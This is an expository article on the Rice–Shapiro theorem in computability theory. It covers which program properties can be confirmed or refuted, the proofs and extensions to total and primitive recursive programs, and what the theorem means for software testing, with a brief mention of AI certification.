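# The Rice–Shapiro theorem: why a program's failures can be confirmed when its correctness cannot

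## What it means to confirm or refute a property of a program

The Rice–Shapiro theorem is a result in computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies what step-by-step procedures can work out. According to the theorem, a general procedure can confirm a property of a program's behaviour exactly when some finite piece of that behaviour is enough to establish it and a machine can list all the pieces that would do so. For example, a program that breaks the rule "never delete this file" does so at a particular moment, and anyone who runs it in the right circumstances for long enough will see the breach. But running a program without a breach, for however long, does not exclude one at the next step. Software testers have dealt with this asymmetry for decades, and it has come up again in attempts to certify AI systems.

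The theorem builds on a handful of older ideas, most of which logicians worked out in the 1930s and 1940s.

### Programs as partial functions

In computability theory, a program takes a natural number as input and, if it halts, outputs a natural number. Numbers are enough because a number can encode a text or a sequence of inputs. The theory sets no limit on time or memory. A program computes a *partial function*, which has a value on each input where the program halts and no value where it runs forever. For example, a program can look for the square root of its input n by trying z = 0, 1, 2 and so on until z × z equals n. It outputs 3 on input 9 but never halts on input 10, so its partial function has no value at 10. A program that halts on every input is *total*.

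A programming language that can express every computation must allow programs that run forever on some inputs. Some languages allow only total programs, which halt on every input, but these languages leave out some computable functions. Suppose that a machine can number the programs of such a language g₀, g₁, g₂ and so on. The function that takes x, runs gₓ on input x and adds 1 to the result is then computable, but no program in the language computes it. If gⱼ did, its output on input j would be 1 greater than itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* (2020) traces a version of this argument to the logicians David Hilbert and Paul Bernays and uses it to motivate the move to partial functions. If programs may run forever, there is no contradiction, because the program that adds 1 never halts on its own number.

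A machine can number all programs because each one is a finite text. It goes through all texts in order of length, and alphabetically within each length, discards those that are not valid programs, and numbers the rest. Given a number, the machine can recover the text and run it, as an interpreter does. Programs can therefore be inputs to other programs, and a checker is a program that takes another program's number as its input.

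Infinitely many programs compute each computable partial function, because a programmer can always pad a program with instructions that add a number and then subtract it again. A *behavioural property* depends only on the partial function that a program computes, so two programs that compute the same function either both have the property or both lack it. For example, halting on input 0 is a behavioural property, but being shorter than a hundred lines is not.

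### Yes, no, and no answer yet

A set of programs is *decidable* if some procedure halts on every program and correctly outputs yes or no. It is *semi-decidable* if some procedure eventually outputs yes for every member and never outputs yes for a non-member, though it may run forever on a non-member. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) compares the second kind of procedure to a smoke alarm, which is conclusive only when it rings. A "procedure" here is anything a program can carry out. By Church's thesis, this covers every mechanical method, including any mechanical analysis of source code, however ingenious.

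A set is semi-decidable exactly when every member, and no non-member, has a finite certificate that passes a mechanical check that always halts. For "this program halts on input 0", the certificate is a number of steps, and the check runs the program for that many steps to see whether it halts. If the program never halts, the search for a certificate goes on forever, although each individual check finishes.

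Equivalently, a set is semi-decidable exactly when a machine can print all its members one by one, in any order. Har-Peled and Parthasarathy (2009) point out in *Dovetailing and non-deterministic Turing machines* that a set is decidable if a machine can print its members in increasing order, since a number that the list has passed over will never appear.

A property is *confirmable* if the set of programs that satisfy it is semi-decidable, and *refutable* if the set of programs that violate it is semi-decidable. In each case, a search eventually identifies every program in the set.

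Emil Post proved in 1944 that a property that is both confirmable and refutable is decidable. The proof is to run the confirming search and the refuting search side by side. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois give this as a loop that simulates each search for i steps, for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stops as soon as one accepts. Every program either has the property or lacks it, so exactly one search eventually accepts. Running the searches one after the other would not work, because the first might never halt. An undecidable property therefore lacks at least one of the two searches.

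### The halting problem

The standard example of an undecidable question is whether a given program halts on a given input. This is the *halting problem*, which goes back to Alan Turing's work of the 1930s. It is semi-decidable, because a machine can run the program on the input and output yes if it halts.

To see that halting is not decidable, suppose that some total program D, given the number of any program and any input, correctly outputs whether that program halts on that input. We can then use D to write a program G that, on input n, runs D to determine whether program n halts on input n. If D outputs yes, G loops forever; if D outputs no, G halts. Since G is a program, it has a number g. When G runs on input g, it loops if D outputs that it halts, and halts if D outputs that it doesn't. D's output is wrong in both cases, so no such D can exist.

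Non-halting is not even semi-decidable. If it were, a machine could decide the halting problem by running the search for halting and the search for non-halting side by side. O’Connor (2023), in *Semi-decidability*, begins with the intuition that an observer cannot learn that a program loops by running it. The theorem also rules out every other method of confirming non-halting that would work for all programs.

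### Searching every input at once

The property "halts on input 0" can be confirmed by running the program, but it is not refutable. The proof uses a translation that recurs throughout the subject. Given any program M and any input w, we can write a new program that ignores its own input, runs M on w, and halts if that run halts. The new program fails to halt on input 0 exactly when M runs forever on w. A procedure that could refute "halts on input 0" for every program that lacks the property would therefore confirm every case of non-halting, which is impossible because the halting problem is undecidable.

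The property "never outputs 0" can be refuted but not confirmed. It covers all inputs, and a program that runs forever without any output has it. A small change to the translation shows why it cannot be confirmed. The new program now runs M on w and outputs 0 if M halts. It never outputs 0 exactly when M runs forever on w, so a procedure that could confirm the property for every program that has it would again confirm non-halting.

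We can refute "never outputs 0" by searching for a violation with *dovetailing*, which runs the program on ever more inputs for ever more steps. In one version, stage k runs the program on inputs 0 to k − 1, for k steps each. Every stage is finite, so an endless run cannot block the search, and every combination of input and step is eventually reached. Testing the inputs one at a time can fail, because if the program runs forever on input 0, the search never reaches input 1, where the violation may lie.

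Suppose a program outputs 0 on input 7 at its fiftieth step. Stage 8 is the first stage to include input 7, but it runs that input for only 8 steps, so the violation doesn't appear until stage 50. If every stage restarts its runs and none halts early, stage k takes k² steps, and the first 50 stages take 1² + 2² + … + 50² = 42,925 simulated steps. A search that stored its unfinished runs and resumed them would need at most 2,500 steps, and a tester who already knew which input to try would need 50.

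A violation on input n at step s appears at stage n + 1 or stage s, whichever is later, so the search eventually finds it. But a thousand stages without a violation do not rule one out, because the program may still output 0 on input 1000, which the search has not yet tried, or on input 0 at step 1001.

The property "halts on every input" can be neither confirmed nor refuted. A finite test covers only finitely many inputs, so it cannot show that the program halts on all of them. It also cannot show that the program fails to halt on some input, because a run that has not halted yet may halt later. The proof of the Rice–Shapiro theorem makes these reasons precise.

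### A short program that nobody could clear

Pérez-Acle gives a less artificial example of a program of unknown status than those translated from M and w. It uses Goldbach's conjecture, which claims that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes (4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5). The program ignores its input and goes through these even numbers in order. For each one, it tries all pairs of smaller primes, which is a finite task. If no pair adds up to the number, the program performs the forbidden action, here outputting 0. Otherwise it moves on to the next even number.

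This program never outputs 0 if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. If the conjecture is false, dovetailing will eventually find an input on which the program outputs 0. If it is true, the search will never end. Pérez-Acle notes that no counterexample is known below 4 × 10¹⁸, and that the program passes every test of up to a million steps. The code is easy to read, but proving that it never outputs 0 would require proving the conjecture.

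The program's status could still be settled. The impossibility results concern a single procedure that has to handle all programs, whereas a proof of Goldbach's conjecture would clear this particular program. Pérez-Acle describes the conjecture as open in November 2026. On the 20th of that month, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, produced a machine-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, and two independent groups confirmed it. If Goldbach's conjecture were proved in the same way, the program's status would no longer be in doubt, but the theorems would still hold, and a programmer could build a similar example from any other unsettled statement of the same form.

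### How many searches a property needs

All three properties depend on whether a run on a given input has halted, or has output 0, by a given step. A machine can always check this by running the program up to that step. The properties differ in the quantifiers ("for some" and "for every") applied to this condition, and logicians classify them by these quantifiers.

| Property | Quantifier form | Name | Confirmable | Refutable |
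|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts on input 0 | For some step s, the run on input 0 has halted by s | Σ1 | Yes | No |
| Never outputs 0 | For every input n and step s, the run on n has not output 0 by s | Π1 | No | Yes |
| Halts on every input | For every input n there is some step s by which the run on n has halted | Π2 | No | No |

The letter Σ means that the first quantifier is "for some", and Π means that it is "for every". The number counts the blocks of consecutive quantifiers of the same kind. "For every input and every step" is one block because a single number can encode the pair, and dovetailing goes through all such pairs. "For every input some step" is two blocks because the step that suffices may depend on the input.

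The Σ1 sets are the semi-decidable ones, and the Π1 sets are their complements. A property is therefore confirmable exactly when the programs that have it form a Σ1 set, refutable when they form a Π1 set, and decidable when the set is both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "halts on every input" as complete for Π2, meaning that every Π2 question can be computably translated into a question about whether a particular program halts on every input. The property therefore cannot be expressed with a single block of quantifiers.

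### What Rice's theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that the only decidable behavioural properties are the trivial ones, those that all programs have or none have. For any other behavioural property, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it.

All three properties in the table are non-trivial, so Rice's theorem shows that each is undecidable. They differ in which answers a search can confirm. A search can eventually find every program that violates "never outputs 0" and every program that satisfies "halts on input 0". For "halts on every input", no search can find all the programs that satisfy the property, or all those that violate it. Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can confirm at least one of the two answers, but it doesn't identify which one or establish whether the other can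 be confirmed. The Rice–Shapiro theorem provides a test for this.

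## The Rice–Shapiro theorem, its proof and its limits

The conjecture behind this test appeared in the same paper as Rice's theorem, *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953). Rice studied the sets of natural numbers that a program can output one by one. Many programs output the same set, in different orders or with repetitions. Rice wanted to know which properties of a set a general procedure can confirm, given any program that outputs it.

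### From Rice's conjecture to a theorem

Rice found a method that yields many such properties. It starts from a list of finite sets, printable by a machine, which he called a *key array*. A set has the corresponding property if it contains every member of at least one set on the list. A procedure can confirm this by running the program and accepting once the outputs include every member of a listed set. If the program's set has the property, this happens after finitely many steps. Rice conjectured that every confirmable property of sets has a key array. The method seemed to him as general as possible for one that a machine can carry out and that depends only on the set.

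He proved two results that support the conjecture. If a confirmable property is true of some set, it is true of some finite set, and if it is true of a finite set, it is true of every set that includes it. But these results do not rule out that the property "contains the number 1, or is exactly the set of even numbers" is confirmable. The set {1} has this property, and so does every set that includes it. The property has no key array, because the set of even numbers has it and no finite set of even numbers does. Proving the conjecture still required showing that a confirmable property of an infinite set is always true of some finite subset of that set.

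John Myhill and John Shepherdson published a theorem in 1955 that fills this gap. They proved that if a computable transformation always turns programs with the same behaviour into programs with the same behaviour, then each output of a transformed program depends on only a finite piece of the original program's behaviour. To apply this to a procedure that confirms a property, we can transform each program p into one that ignores its input, runs the procedure on p and halts if the procedure accepts. The new program halts exactly when p has the property, so a finite piece of p's behaviour is enough to establish it.

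Rice (1956), in *On completely recursively enumerable classes and their key arrays*, returned to the subject and numbered finite sets so that a machine can list infinitely many of them and give each one in full. The theorem is also named after Norman Shapiro, a student of Alonzo Church at Princeton. Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, cites Shapiro's *Degrees of computability* (1956) for the result.

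### The theorem

The version for partial functions uses *finite functions*, which are finite tables of input-output pairs with at most one output for each input. A partial function f *extends* a finite function if f has the listed output on every listed input, whatever it does on other inputs. The finite function is then a *finite subfunction* of f.

> **Rice–Shapiro theorem.** A behavioural property is confirmable if and only if a machine can print a list of finite functions such that a program has the property exactly when the partial function it computes extends at least one function on the list.

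For "outputs 5 on input 3", the list has one entry, the table with the single pair (3, 5). For "outputs 0 on some input", it has infinitely many entries, the tables with the single pair (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and so on. For "halts on at least two inputs", it contains every table with two pairs. If the list is empty, no program has the property. If the list contains the empty table, every program has the property, because every function extends it.

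In *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute*, Hoyrup and Rojas write a confirmable property of a function f as a possibly infinite list of alternatives, each specifying the values of f on finitely many inputs.

### Why every confirmable property has this form

Suppose a procedure C confirms a property P, and a computable partial function f has P. Then every computable function g that extends f also has P.

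To see this, suppose that g lacks P. Take any program M and input w, and write a program A that runs two computations in parallel on input x. The first runs a program for f on x. The second runs M on w and, if M halts, runs a program for g on x. A outputs whichever value it obtains first.

If M runs forever on w, A computes f. If M halts, A computes g. Where f has a value, g has the same value, so it does not matter which run finishes first. On all other inputs, only g can supply a value. So A has P exactly when M runs forever on w. Running C on A would then confirm every case of non-halting, which is impossible. Therefore g has P.

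When M halts, A can add outputs on inputs where it had none, but it cannot withdraw an output. This is why a confirmable property must still hold when a program gains outputs, but need not hold when the program loses them.

P must also be true of some finite subfunction of f. Suppose it is true of none, and let B be a program that, on input x, first runs M on w for x steps. If M halts within those steps, B runs forever; otherwise B computes f on x. If M never halts, B computes f and has P. If M halts at step s, B has outputs only on inputs below s, so it computes a finite subfunction of f and lacks P. C would again confirm that M never halts on w.

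For example, let f output 5 on every input, and let P be the property of halting on every input. If M halts at step 1,000,000, then B outputs 5 on inputs 0 to 999,999 and runs forever on every later input. Someone who tests only the first million inputs cannot tell B from a program that always halts.

A machine can now print the list. It goes through all finite functions and turns each into a program that looks up its input in the function's table and runs forever if the input is not there. It runs C on all these programs by dovetailing and prints each finite function whose program C accepts. Rice, in a 1953 footnote, credits this step for sets to the logician J. C. E. Dekker. If f has P, some finite subfunction of f has P and appears on the list. If f extends a function on the list, f has P because that function does.

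The converse uses Rice's original method. Given a list of finite functions, a procedure dovetails the program on all inputs and records each input-output pair it observes, while also generating the list. It accepts the program when the record contains every pair of some listed function. If the program extends a listed function, all of that function's finitely many pairs are recorded after finitely many steps, and the procedure accepts. The procedure never accepts a program that extends no listed function.

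The machine must give each table in full and mark where it ends, which is the purpose of Rice's numbering. If a machine printed the pairs one at a time and never marked the end, the procedure could not determine whether the program still had to produce another pair.

### A witness that no procedure can recognise

A property can have a finite witness in every program that satisfies it and still not be confirmable, because a machine may be unable to list the witnesses. One example is the property "halts on some input that codes a non-halting computation", where each number codes a program together with an input for it.

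If a program has this property, a single halting run is enough to give it that property. Suppose the program halts on input 812, and 812 codes a computation that runs forever. The program then has the property whatever it does on other inputs. But an observer who sees it halt on 812 doesn't learn that 812 codes a non-halting computation.

No method can fill this gap for all programs. Given any number n, we can write a program that halts on input n and runs forever on every other input. This program has the property exactly when n codes a non-halting computation, so a procedure that could confirm the property for every program that has it could also confirm that any non-halting computation never halts, which no procedure can do.

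### The program that never halts

A program that runs forever on every input computes the function with no values, which every partial function extends. If a confirmable property is true of this program, it is therefore true of every program. So if a yes-or-no question has different answers for different programs, only the answer that is wrong for this program can be confirmable.

It follows that a non-trivial property and its negation cannot both be confirmable, because the program that never halts has one of the two, and that one is not confirmable. A property is refutable when its negation is confirmable, so a non-trivial property is at best refutable if the never-halting program has it, and at best confirmable otherwise.

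A program that never halts satisfies every prohibition on output, because it outputs nothing. So no general procedure can confirm that a program obeys such a prohibition, unless no program can violate it. A program that never halts also fails every requirement to produce an output, and no general procedure can confirm that a program fails such a requirement.

Rice's theorem follows at once, because a decidable property is both confirmable and refutable. Rice's own proof worked with sets and used the largest one, the set of all natural numbers. Every other set is contained in it, so a confirmable property that is true of any set is also true of the largest. A property and its negation cannot both be true of that set. This argument does not carry over directly to partial functions, because no function extends all the others. For example, one function may output 5 on input 3 while another outputs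 6, and no function can extend both.

### Nine properties

The answer that is correct for the never-halting program is the one we cannot confirm. To find out whether we can confirm the other answer, we look for finite tables that establish it and check whether a machine can list them.

| Property | True of the never-halting program | Confirmable | Refutable | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs 5 on input 3 | No | Yes | No | The pair (3, 5) establishes it |
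| Outputs 5 on input 3 if it halts there | Yes | No | Yes | Any other output on input 3 violates it |
| Halts on at least ten inputs | No | Yes | No | Ten halting runs establish it |
| Never outputs 0 | Yes | No | Yes | A single output of 0 violates it |
| Outputs 5 on input 3 and never outputs 0 | No | No | No | An output of 0 can follow any finite table |
| Halts on every input | No | No | No | A finite table leaves most inputs open |
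| Halts on only finitely many inputs | Yes | No | No | A finite table cannot show infinitely many halting runs |
| Computes the same function as a given program that halts on at least one input | No | No | No | A finite table leaves room for a difference |
| Halts on some input that codes a non-halting computation | No | No | No | No machine can list the tables |

The first two rows differ only in whether running forever on input 3 counts as a violation. It does in the first row, and no general procedure can detect it. In the second row, every violation is a wrong output, which running the program will reveal.

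The requirement "outputs 5 on input 3 and never outputs 0" combines a task with a prohibition. One search can confirm that a program performs the task, and another can detect a violation of the prohibition, but neither is enough for the combination. A program may output 5 on input 3 and output 0 much later, so observing correct outputs can never confirm that it meets both requirements. A program may also fail by running forever on input 3 without ever outputting 0, in which case a search for violations finds nothing. Someone with both requirements can still run the two searches separately, one to confirm the task and the other to look for a 0.

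Equivalence to a given program is never confirmable. If the given program halts on every input, no finite table establishes equivalence, because a program can agree with the table and differ elsewhere. If the given program runs forever on some input, another program can match all its outputs and also produce an output on that input. Similarly, in Rice's setting of sets, no property true of exactly one set is confirmable.

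Whether a procedure can confirm that a program is not equivalent to a given one depends on the given program. If the given program halts on at least one input, the never-halting program is not equivalent to it, so the procedure would have to reject the never-halting program. By the theorem, it would then reject every program, including the given one, so no such procedure exists. Suppose a programmer rewrites a program to make it faster. If the old and new versions output different values on some input, running both by dovetailing will reveal this. But if the only difference is that the new version runs forever on some input where the old one has an output, the comparison never ends. Non-equivalence can be confirmed when the given program never halts on any input, because a program that is not equivalent to it must halt on some input, and a search can find that halting run.

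### Reading the code and running the program

*The theorem of Rice-Shapiro* (1998), a set of lecture notes on computability, explains the result informally. A confirming procedure accepts after finitely many steps, so it can test only finitely many inputs. It also cannot establish that the program will never halt on inputs where it has not yet halted, so extra outputs there cannot change the procedure's answer.

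This explanation fits a procedure that runs the program and watches the outputs, but the procedure also has the code and might analyse it without running it. The proof covers this case too, because it does not depend on how C works. Hoyrup and Rojas note that, for properties of partial functions, a computer that reads the code can confirm exactly the same properties as one that only runs the program.

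The comparison applies to general procedures. For a single program, reading the code can be far more informative than running it. Anyone who reads a one-line program that outputs 5 on every input can see that it never outputs 0, which no finite number of runs would establish. A procedure could accept this program and many others by examining their code, but it would still miss some programs that never output 0, perhaps including complicated ones that compute the same function. Rice noted in 1953 that special methods exist for particular functions.

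Whether reading a program's code reveals more than running it also depends on what counts as an answer. Suppose a procedure starts at "no", may change to "yes", and may later change back to "no" once. Hoyrup and Rojas cite a 1984 result by Victor Selivanov that, for some property of partial functions, a procedure of this kind succeeds if it can read the code but fails if it can only run the program. In ordinary confirmation, the procedure cannot withdraw a "yes".

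The equality can also fail if the procedure has help that no program can supply, such as a device that correctly answers every halting question. Someone with the device and the code could establish that a program never halts on any input. They would ask the device about a search that interleaves runs of the program on all inputs and halts if any run halts. Someone with the device who sees only the program's outputs has no program to ask about, and however long they wait without seeing an output, one could still appear.

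Mathematicians have extended the theorem from programs on natural numbers to other kinds of data. Korovina and Kudinov (2017), in *The Rice-Shapiro Theorem in Computable Topology*, give conditions under which it holds for the computable elements of a space. They also construct a space where a version of Rice's theorem holds but the Rice–Shapiro theorem fails, so the latter requires stronger assumptions about the space.

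### Programs that always halt

Suppose every program submitted to a procedure is guaranteed to be total, so the procedure has to be right only about total programs. "Outputs 5 on input 3" then becomes decidable, because a run on input 3 always ends. The proof of the Rice–Shapiro theorem no longer applies, because program B runs forever on some inputs whenever M halts, and the guarantee excludes such programs.

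Rice considered total programs in 1953, but only for properties of the set of numbers that a program outputs. If some non-empty sets have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide the property, even for programs guaranteed to be total. A number that has not yet been output may still appear on a later input.

A few years later, Georg Kreisel, Daniel Lacombe and Joseph Shoenfield, and independently Grigori Tseitin, found the answer for properties of the function itself. The Kreisel–Lacombe–Shoenfield–Tseitin theorem applies to any such property that some procedure D decides for all total programs. For every total computable function f, there is a number s such that every total computable function that agrees with f on the inputs below s has the property if and only if f does. Although D may read the code, a finite number of the function's values always determines D's answer.

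The proof uses a program that changes its behaviour once D outputs yes. Suppose that f has the property. Let T be a program that, on input x, runs D on T's own code for x steps. (A theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can use its own code.) If D has not yet output yes, T outputs f(x). D must eventually output yes, because otherwise T would compute f on every input and D would be wrong about T. Let s be the step at which D outputs yes. On inputs below s, T has the same outputs as f.

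On inputs from s upwards, T searches for a total function that agrees with f below s and for which D outputs no. If it finds one, it outputs the values of that function. But then T computes a total function without the property, although D has output yes for T. Since D is correct on total programs, the search cannot succeed. So every total computable function that agrees with f below s has the property, provided that the search would find a counterexample if there were one. (If the search runs forever, T is not total, and D's answer about it does not matter.)

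A machine cannot list all total computable functions, so T searches only those that output 0 from some input onwards, which a machine can list and which are sufficient. Suppose that g is a counterexample. We can write a program that copies g on the inputs below s, continues to copy it until D outputs no on this new program, and outputs 0 from then on. D must eventually output no, since otherwise the program would compute g. The new program is therefore a counterexample that T can find. If f lacks the property, the proof is the same with yes and no exchanged.

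### Friedberg's counterexample

For decidable properties of total programs, then, having a program's code offers no advantage over running it. Richard Friedberg showed in 1958 that having the code does offer an advantage for confirmable properties. Hoyrup and Rojas present his example using program length in bits. A number n is *compressible* if some program shorter than log₂ n bits outputs it. For instance, 2 to the power of 1,000,000 is compressible because a short program can compute it by multiplying repeatedly by 2.

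There are 2ᵏ numbers from 1 to 2ᵏ, but only 2ᵏ − 1 programs shorter than k bits, so at least one of these numbers is incompressible. Many short programs either never halt or output the same number as another program, and as k grows this leaves infinitely many incompressible numbers.

Friedberg's property is true of a total function f in two cases: f outputs 0 on every input, or the first input on which f does not output 0 is a compressible number. Suppose that a procedure receives a total program p of length L bits. Let c be the number of extra bits needed to turn p into a program that runs p on inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and outputs the first input on which p does not output 0. The procedure then works as follows:

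1. It runs p on every input from 0 to 2 to the power of L + c. All these runs halt, because p is total.
2. If every output is 0, it accepts.
3. If the first output other than 0 occurs on input n, it runs all programs shorter than log₂ n bits side by side and accepts if one of them outputs n.

Accepting p in step 2 is correct even if p has an output other than 0 on a larger input. If the first such input is n, then n is greater than 2^(L + c), so log₂ n is greater than L + c. A program of length L + c outputs n, so n is compressible and p has the property. If p always outputs 0, it also has the property. In step 3, the search succeeds exactly when n is compressible.

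An observer who sees only the outputs cannot confirm this property. To confirm it for the function that always outputs 0, the observer would have to accept after seeing finitely many zeros, say on all inputs up to N. But some total function outputs 0 on all inputs up to N and first outputs something else on an incompressible number above N. The observer would accept this function too, although it lacks the property.

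The procedure is useful only in theory, because for L + c = 100 it has to run the program on about 10³⁰ inputs. It uses the code only to find the program's length, and otherwise just runs the program. Hoyrup and Rojas proved that, for total programs, no more is ever needed from the code. A procedure can confirm a property of a total program's function by reading the code exactly when a procedure can confirm it by running the program, given any upper bound on the length of the shortest program for that function. So a tester who can't see the code, but knows it is at most a million bits long, can confirm every property that a general method can confirm by reading the code.

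### Restricted languages

Loop is one language that allows only total programs. A Loop program fixes the number of repetitions of each loop before the loop begins. Loop programs compute the *primitive recursive* functions, which include addition, multiplication, testing for primes and most other functions in everyday use.

Armando Matos conjectured that, for these functions, one can decide no more by reading a program than by running it. *On the possibility of a Rice-like Theorem for primite recursive functions* (Matos, 2015) reproduces an example by Mathieu Hoyrup that refutes the conjecture. Stated with concrete numbers, the example concerns the property a function f has when, for every n, some Loop program of at most n + 100 symbols has the same outputs as f on the first n inputs.

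A procedure can decide this condition from the code, even though it covers infinitely many values of n. Suppose the program for f has 5,000 symbols. For n = 4,900 and above, the condition holds because the program itself has at most n + 100 symbols. For each n from 0 to 4,899, the procedure lists all Loop programs of at most n + 100 symbols, runs them on the first n inputs and compares their outputs with those of f. Every Loop program halts, so the procedure always finishes.

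An observer without the code can refute the property but never confirm it. After any n outputs, only finitely many Loop programs are short enough to satisfy the condition for n + 1, so only finitely many next outputs are compatible with the property. Any other number violates it, and the observer cannot rule out such an output in advance.

Hoyrup then characterised all the confirmable properties in languages of this kind. His theorem covers any class of total functions whose programs a machine can list, such as the functions computable in polynomial time. As in the Rice–Shapiro theorem, each confirmable property is a list of alternatives that a machine can print, and each alternative specifies finitely many outputs of f. In Hoyrup's theorem, an alternative also limits the size of the shortest program that reproduces the first n outputs, and this limit grows with n.

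Again, the only useful information the code adds is the program's size, and the proof is short in these languages. Suppose an observer can run a hidden program and knows that it is one of the first k programs in the list. The observer runs all k programs alongside the hidden one and eliminates any whose output differs from its output, while also applying the confirming procedure to all k. The observer accepts the hidden program once the procedure has accepted every program that remains. If the hidden program has the property, this eventually happens, because every program that computes the same function also has the property and the others are eliminated. If it lacks the property, it remains on the list and the procedure never accepts it.

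### A rule that stays refutable only

These advantages do not extend to simple rules about all inputs. For total programs, "always outputs 0" is refutable by running the program on inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on until it gives another output. Dovetailing is unnecessary because every run ends.

To show that the rule is not confirmable, we can take any program M and input w and write a new program. On input x, the new program runs M on w for x steps, then outputs 1 if M has halted and 0 otherwise. This program is total, and it outputs 0 on every input if and only if M runs forever on w. A procedure that could confirm the rule for every total program that obeys it would therefore confirm non-halting.

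The same proof applies to Loop programs, because the new program simulates a number of steps that is set before the simulation starts, so we can write it in Loop. If we exchange the outputs 0 and 1, the proof also shows that "never outputs 0" is not confirmable for Loop programs. Matos accordingly lists "outputs 0 on some input" as undecidable for primitive recursive functions.

Friedberg's property is true of the function that always outputs 0, but it is still confirmable because it is also true of many other functions. These include every function whose first nonzero output comes at an input so large, relative to the program's length, that the input is compressible. By contrast, a single exception, however late, violates the rule "always outputs 0". For total programs, this rule becomes decidable if it covers only a fixed, finite range of inputs. To check all 32-bit inputs, a procedure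 would need to run the program 4,294,967,296 times.

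## Testing and proving programs since the 1960s

A tester who has run a program for a month without seeing a 0 may still have to say whether it obeys the rule "never outputs 0". The tester can answer "compliant" for now and change the answer if the program outputs a 0. The answer changes at most once, and it is right from some point on.

### Verdicts that may change

Two papers in the March 1965 issue of *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* studied which problems procedures can solve by giving such provisional verdicts. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, considers procedures that produce an endless sequence of guesses. A procedure solves a problem *in the limit* if, from some point onwards, all its guesses are correct and the same. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, similarly lets a procedure change its answer any finite number of times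 and requires only that the last answer be right.

For "never outputs 0", the procedure dovetails the program and guesses "compliant" after every stage until a 0 appears, and "violation" from then on. If the program complies, every guess is right. If it outputs 0 on input 7 at its fiftieth step, the first 49 guesses are wrong and all later ones are right.

In general, nobody can tell when "compliant" has become the final answer. A procedure that could detect this for every compliant program would confirm the property, which is impossible. No computable formula can give, for each program, a stage by which every violation must have appeared, because a tester could then run the program up to that stage and decide whether it complies.

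Provisional verdicts also work for some properties that are neither confirmable nor refutable. For "outputs 5 on input 3 and never outputs 0", the procedure starts with "no", changes to "yes" when the program outputs 5 on input 3, and goes back to "no" for good if the program outputs 0, so it changes its answer at most twice. Putnam proved that a procedure with a fixed limit on the number of changes exists for exactly those properties that can be built from semi-decidable ones with "and", "or" and "not".

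No procedure can correctly determine whether each program halts on every input, even if it may revise its guess any finite number of times before settling. Suppose such a procedure existed. We could then write a program that, on input n, runs the procedure on the program's own code and halts once the procedure has guessed "no" n times. If the guesses settle on "yes", there are only finitely many "no"s, so the program runs forever on all large enough inputs. If they settle on "no", the program eventually counts n "no"s whatever n is, so it halts on every input. The final guess is wrong in both cases, so no such procedure exists.

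Putnam observes that someone who always relies on the latest answer will make only finitely many mistakes. Kelly (2003), in *Uncomputability*, recommends judging uncomputable problems by the standard that many philosophers already apply to science, where inquiry may converge to the truth without anyone being able to tell that it has. For a prohibition, however, only a violation corrects a mistaken verdict. If the rule is "never delete this file", the correction comes only after the file has been deleted.

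### Dijkstra's remark

Programmers came to a similar conclusion from practice. *Software Engineering Techniques* (Buxton and Randell, 1970), the report on a NATO conference held in Rome in October 1969, records a disagreement between the computer scientists Alan Perlis and Edsger Dijkstra. Perlis thought that a number of properly chosen test cases would be enough to test a program, and that the difficulty was finding them. Dijkstra replied that testing shows the presence of bugs, not their absence.

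The remark became famous in a slightly longer form. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, presents it as the corollary of an argument about a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers in a machine at his university. There are 2⁵⁴ pairs of such integers, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁶. Trying them all at 20 microseconds per multiplication would take about 11,400 years. A tester can therefore check only a tiny sample, which may leave out whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that nobody can convincingly demonstrate that a mechanism is correct while treating it as a black box, and that one has to consider its internal structure.

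He added that large programs need very reliable parts. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability roughly pᴺ. With 1,000 components that are each 99.9% likely to be correct, this is about 37%.

Dijkstra's argument about the multiplier is about how long testing would take. The circuit accepts finitely many inputs, so someone with enough time could confirm that it is correct by trying them all. The Rice–Shapiro theorem supports his remark when there are infinitely many inputs or a run may never end, because no amount of time is then enough to confirm a rule such as "never outputs 0". The theorem is compatible with his advice to study the structure of the program at hand, because it limits only procedures that must handle every program.

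The claim that tests can show the presence of bugs has an exception, since a test can reveal a wrong output but not that a program will run forever. Programmers usually avoid this problem by setting a deadline, so that a late answer counts as a failure the test can detect.

### When a finite set of tests is enough

Perlis's position is correct if the tester already knows something about the program. In the simplest case, the rule being tested covers few enough inputs to try them all. The online essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* gives the example of the roughly 7.3 million dates within 10,000 years of today.

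Tests can also settle whether a program follows a rule about infinitely many inputs if the tester can narrow down what the program might compute. Suppose a program should output n² + n on every input n, and its code consists of additions and at most one multiplication, with no loops or branches. The program then computes a polynomial in n of degree at most 2, so if it outputs 0, 2 and 6 on inputs 0, 1 and 2, it is correct on every input.

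This is because a polynomial of degree at most d that is zero at d + 1 points is zero everywhere. If the program's polynomial and the intended one agree at d + 1 points, their difference has degree at most d and is zero at those points, so the two polynomials are identical. Without the limit on the degree, the three tests would prove very little, since n² + n + n(n − 1)(n − 2) passes all of them but gives 18 instead of 12 on input 3.

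The number of tests needed grows as the assumption weakens. If the tester knows only that the degree is at most 100, 101 tests are necessary. If the tester knows that the program computes a polynomial but knows no limit on its degree, no finite number is enough, because one can always add a term that is zero at every tested input. *A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications* (Bernot, 1992) makes the general point that the size of a test set depends on the strength of the hypotheses behind it. The tester also needs a reason to believe the hypothesis, which test results alone do not provide. In the example, that reason comes from reading the code.

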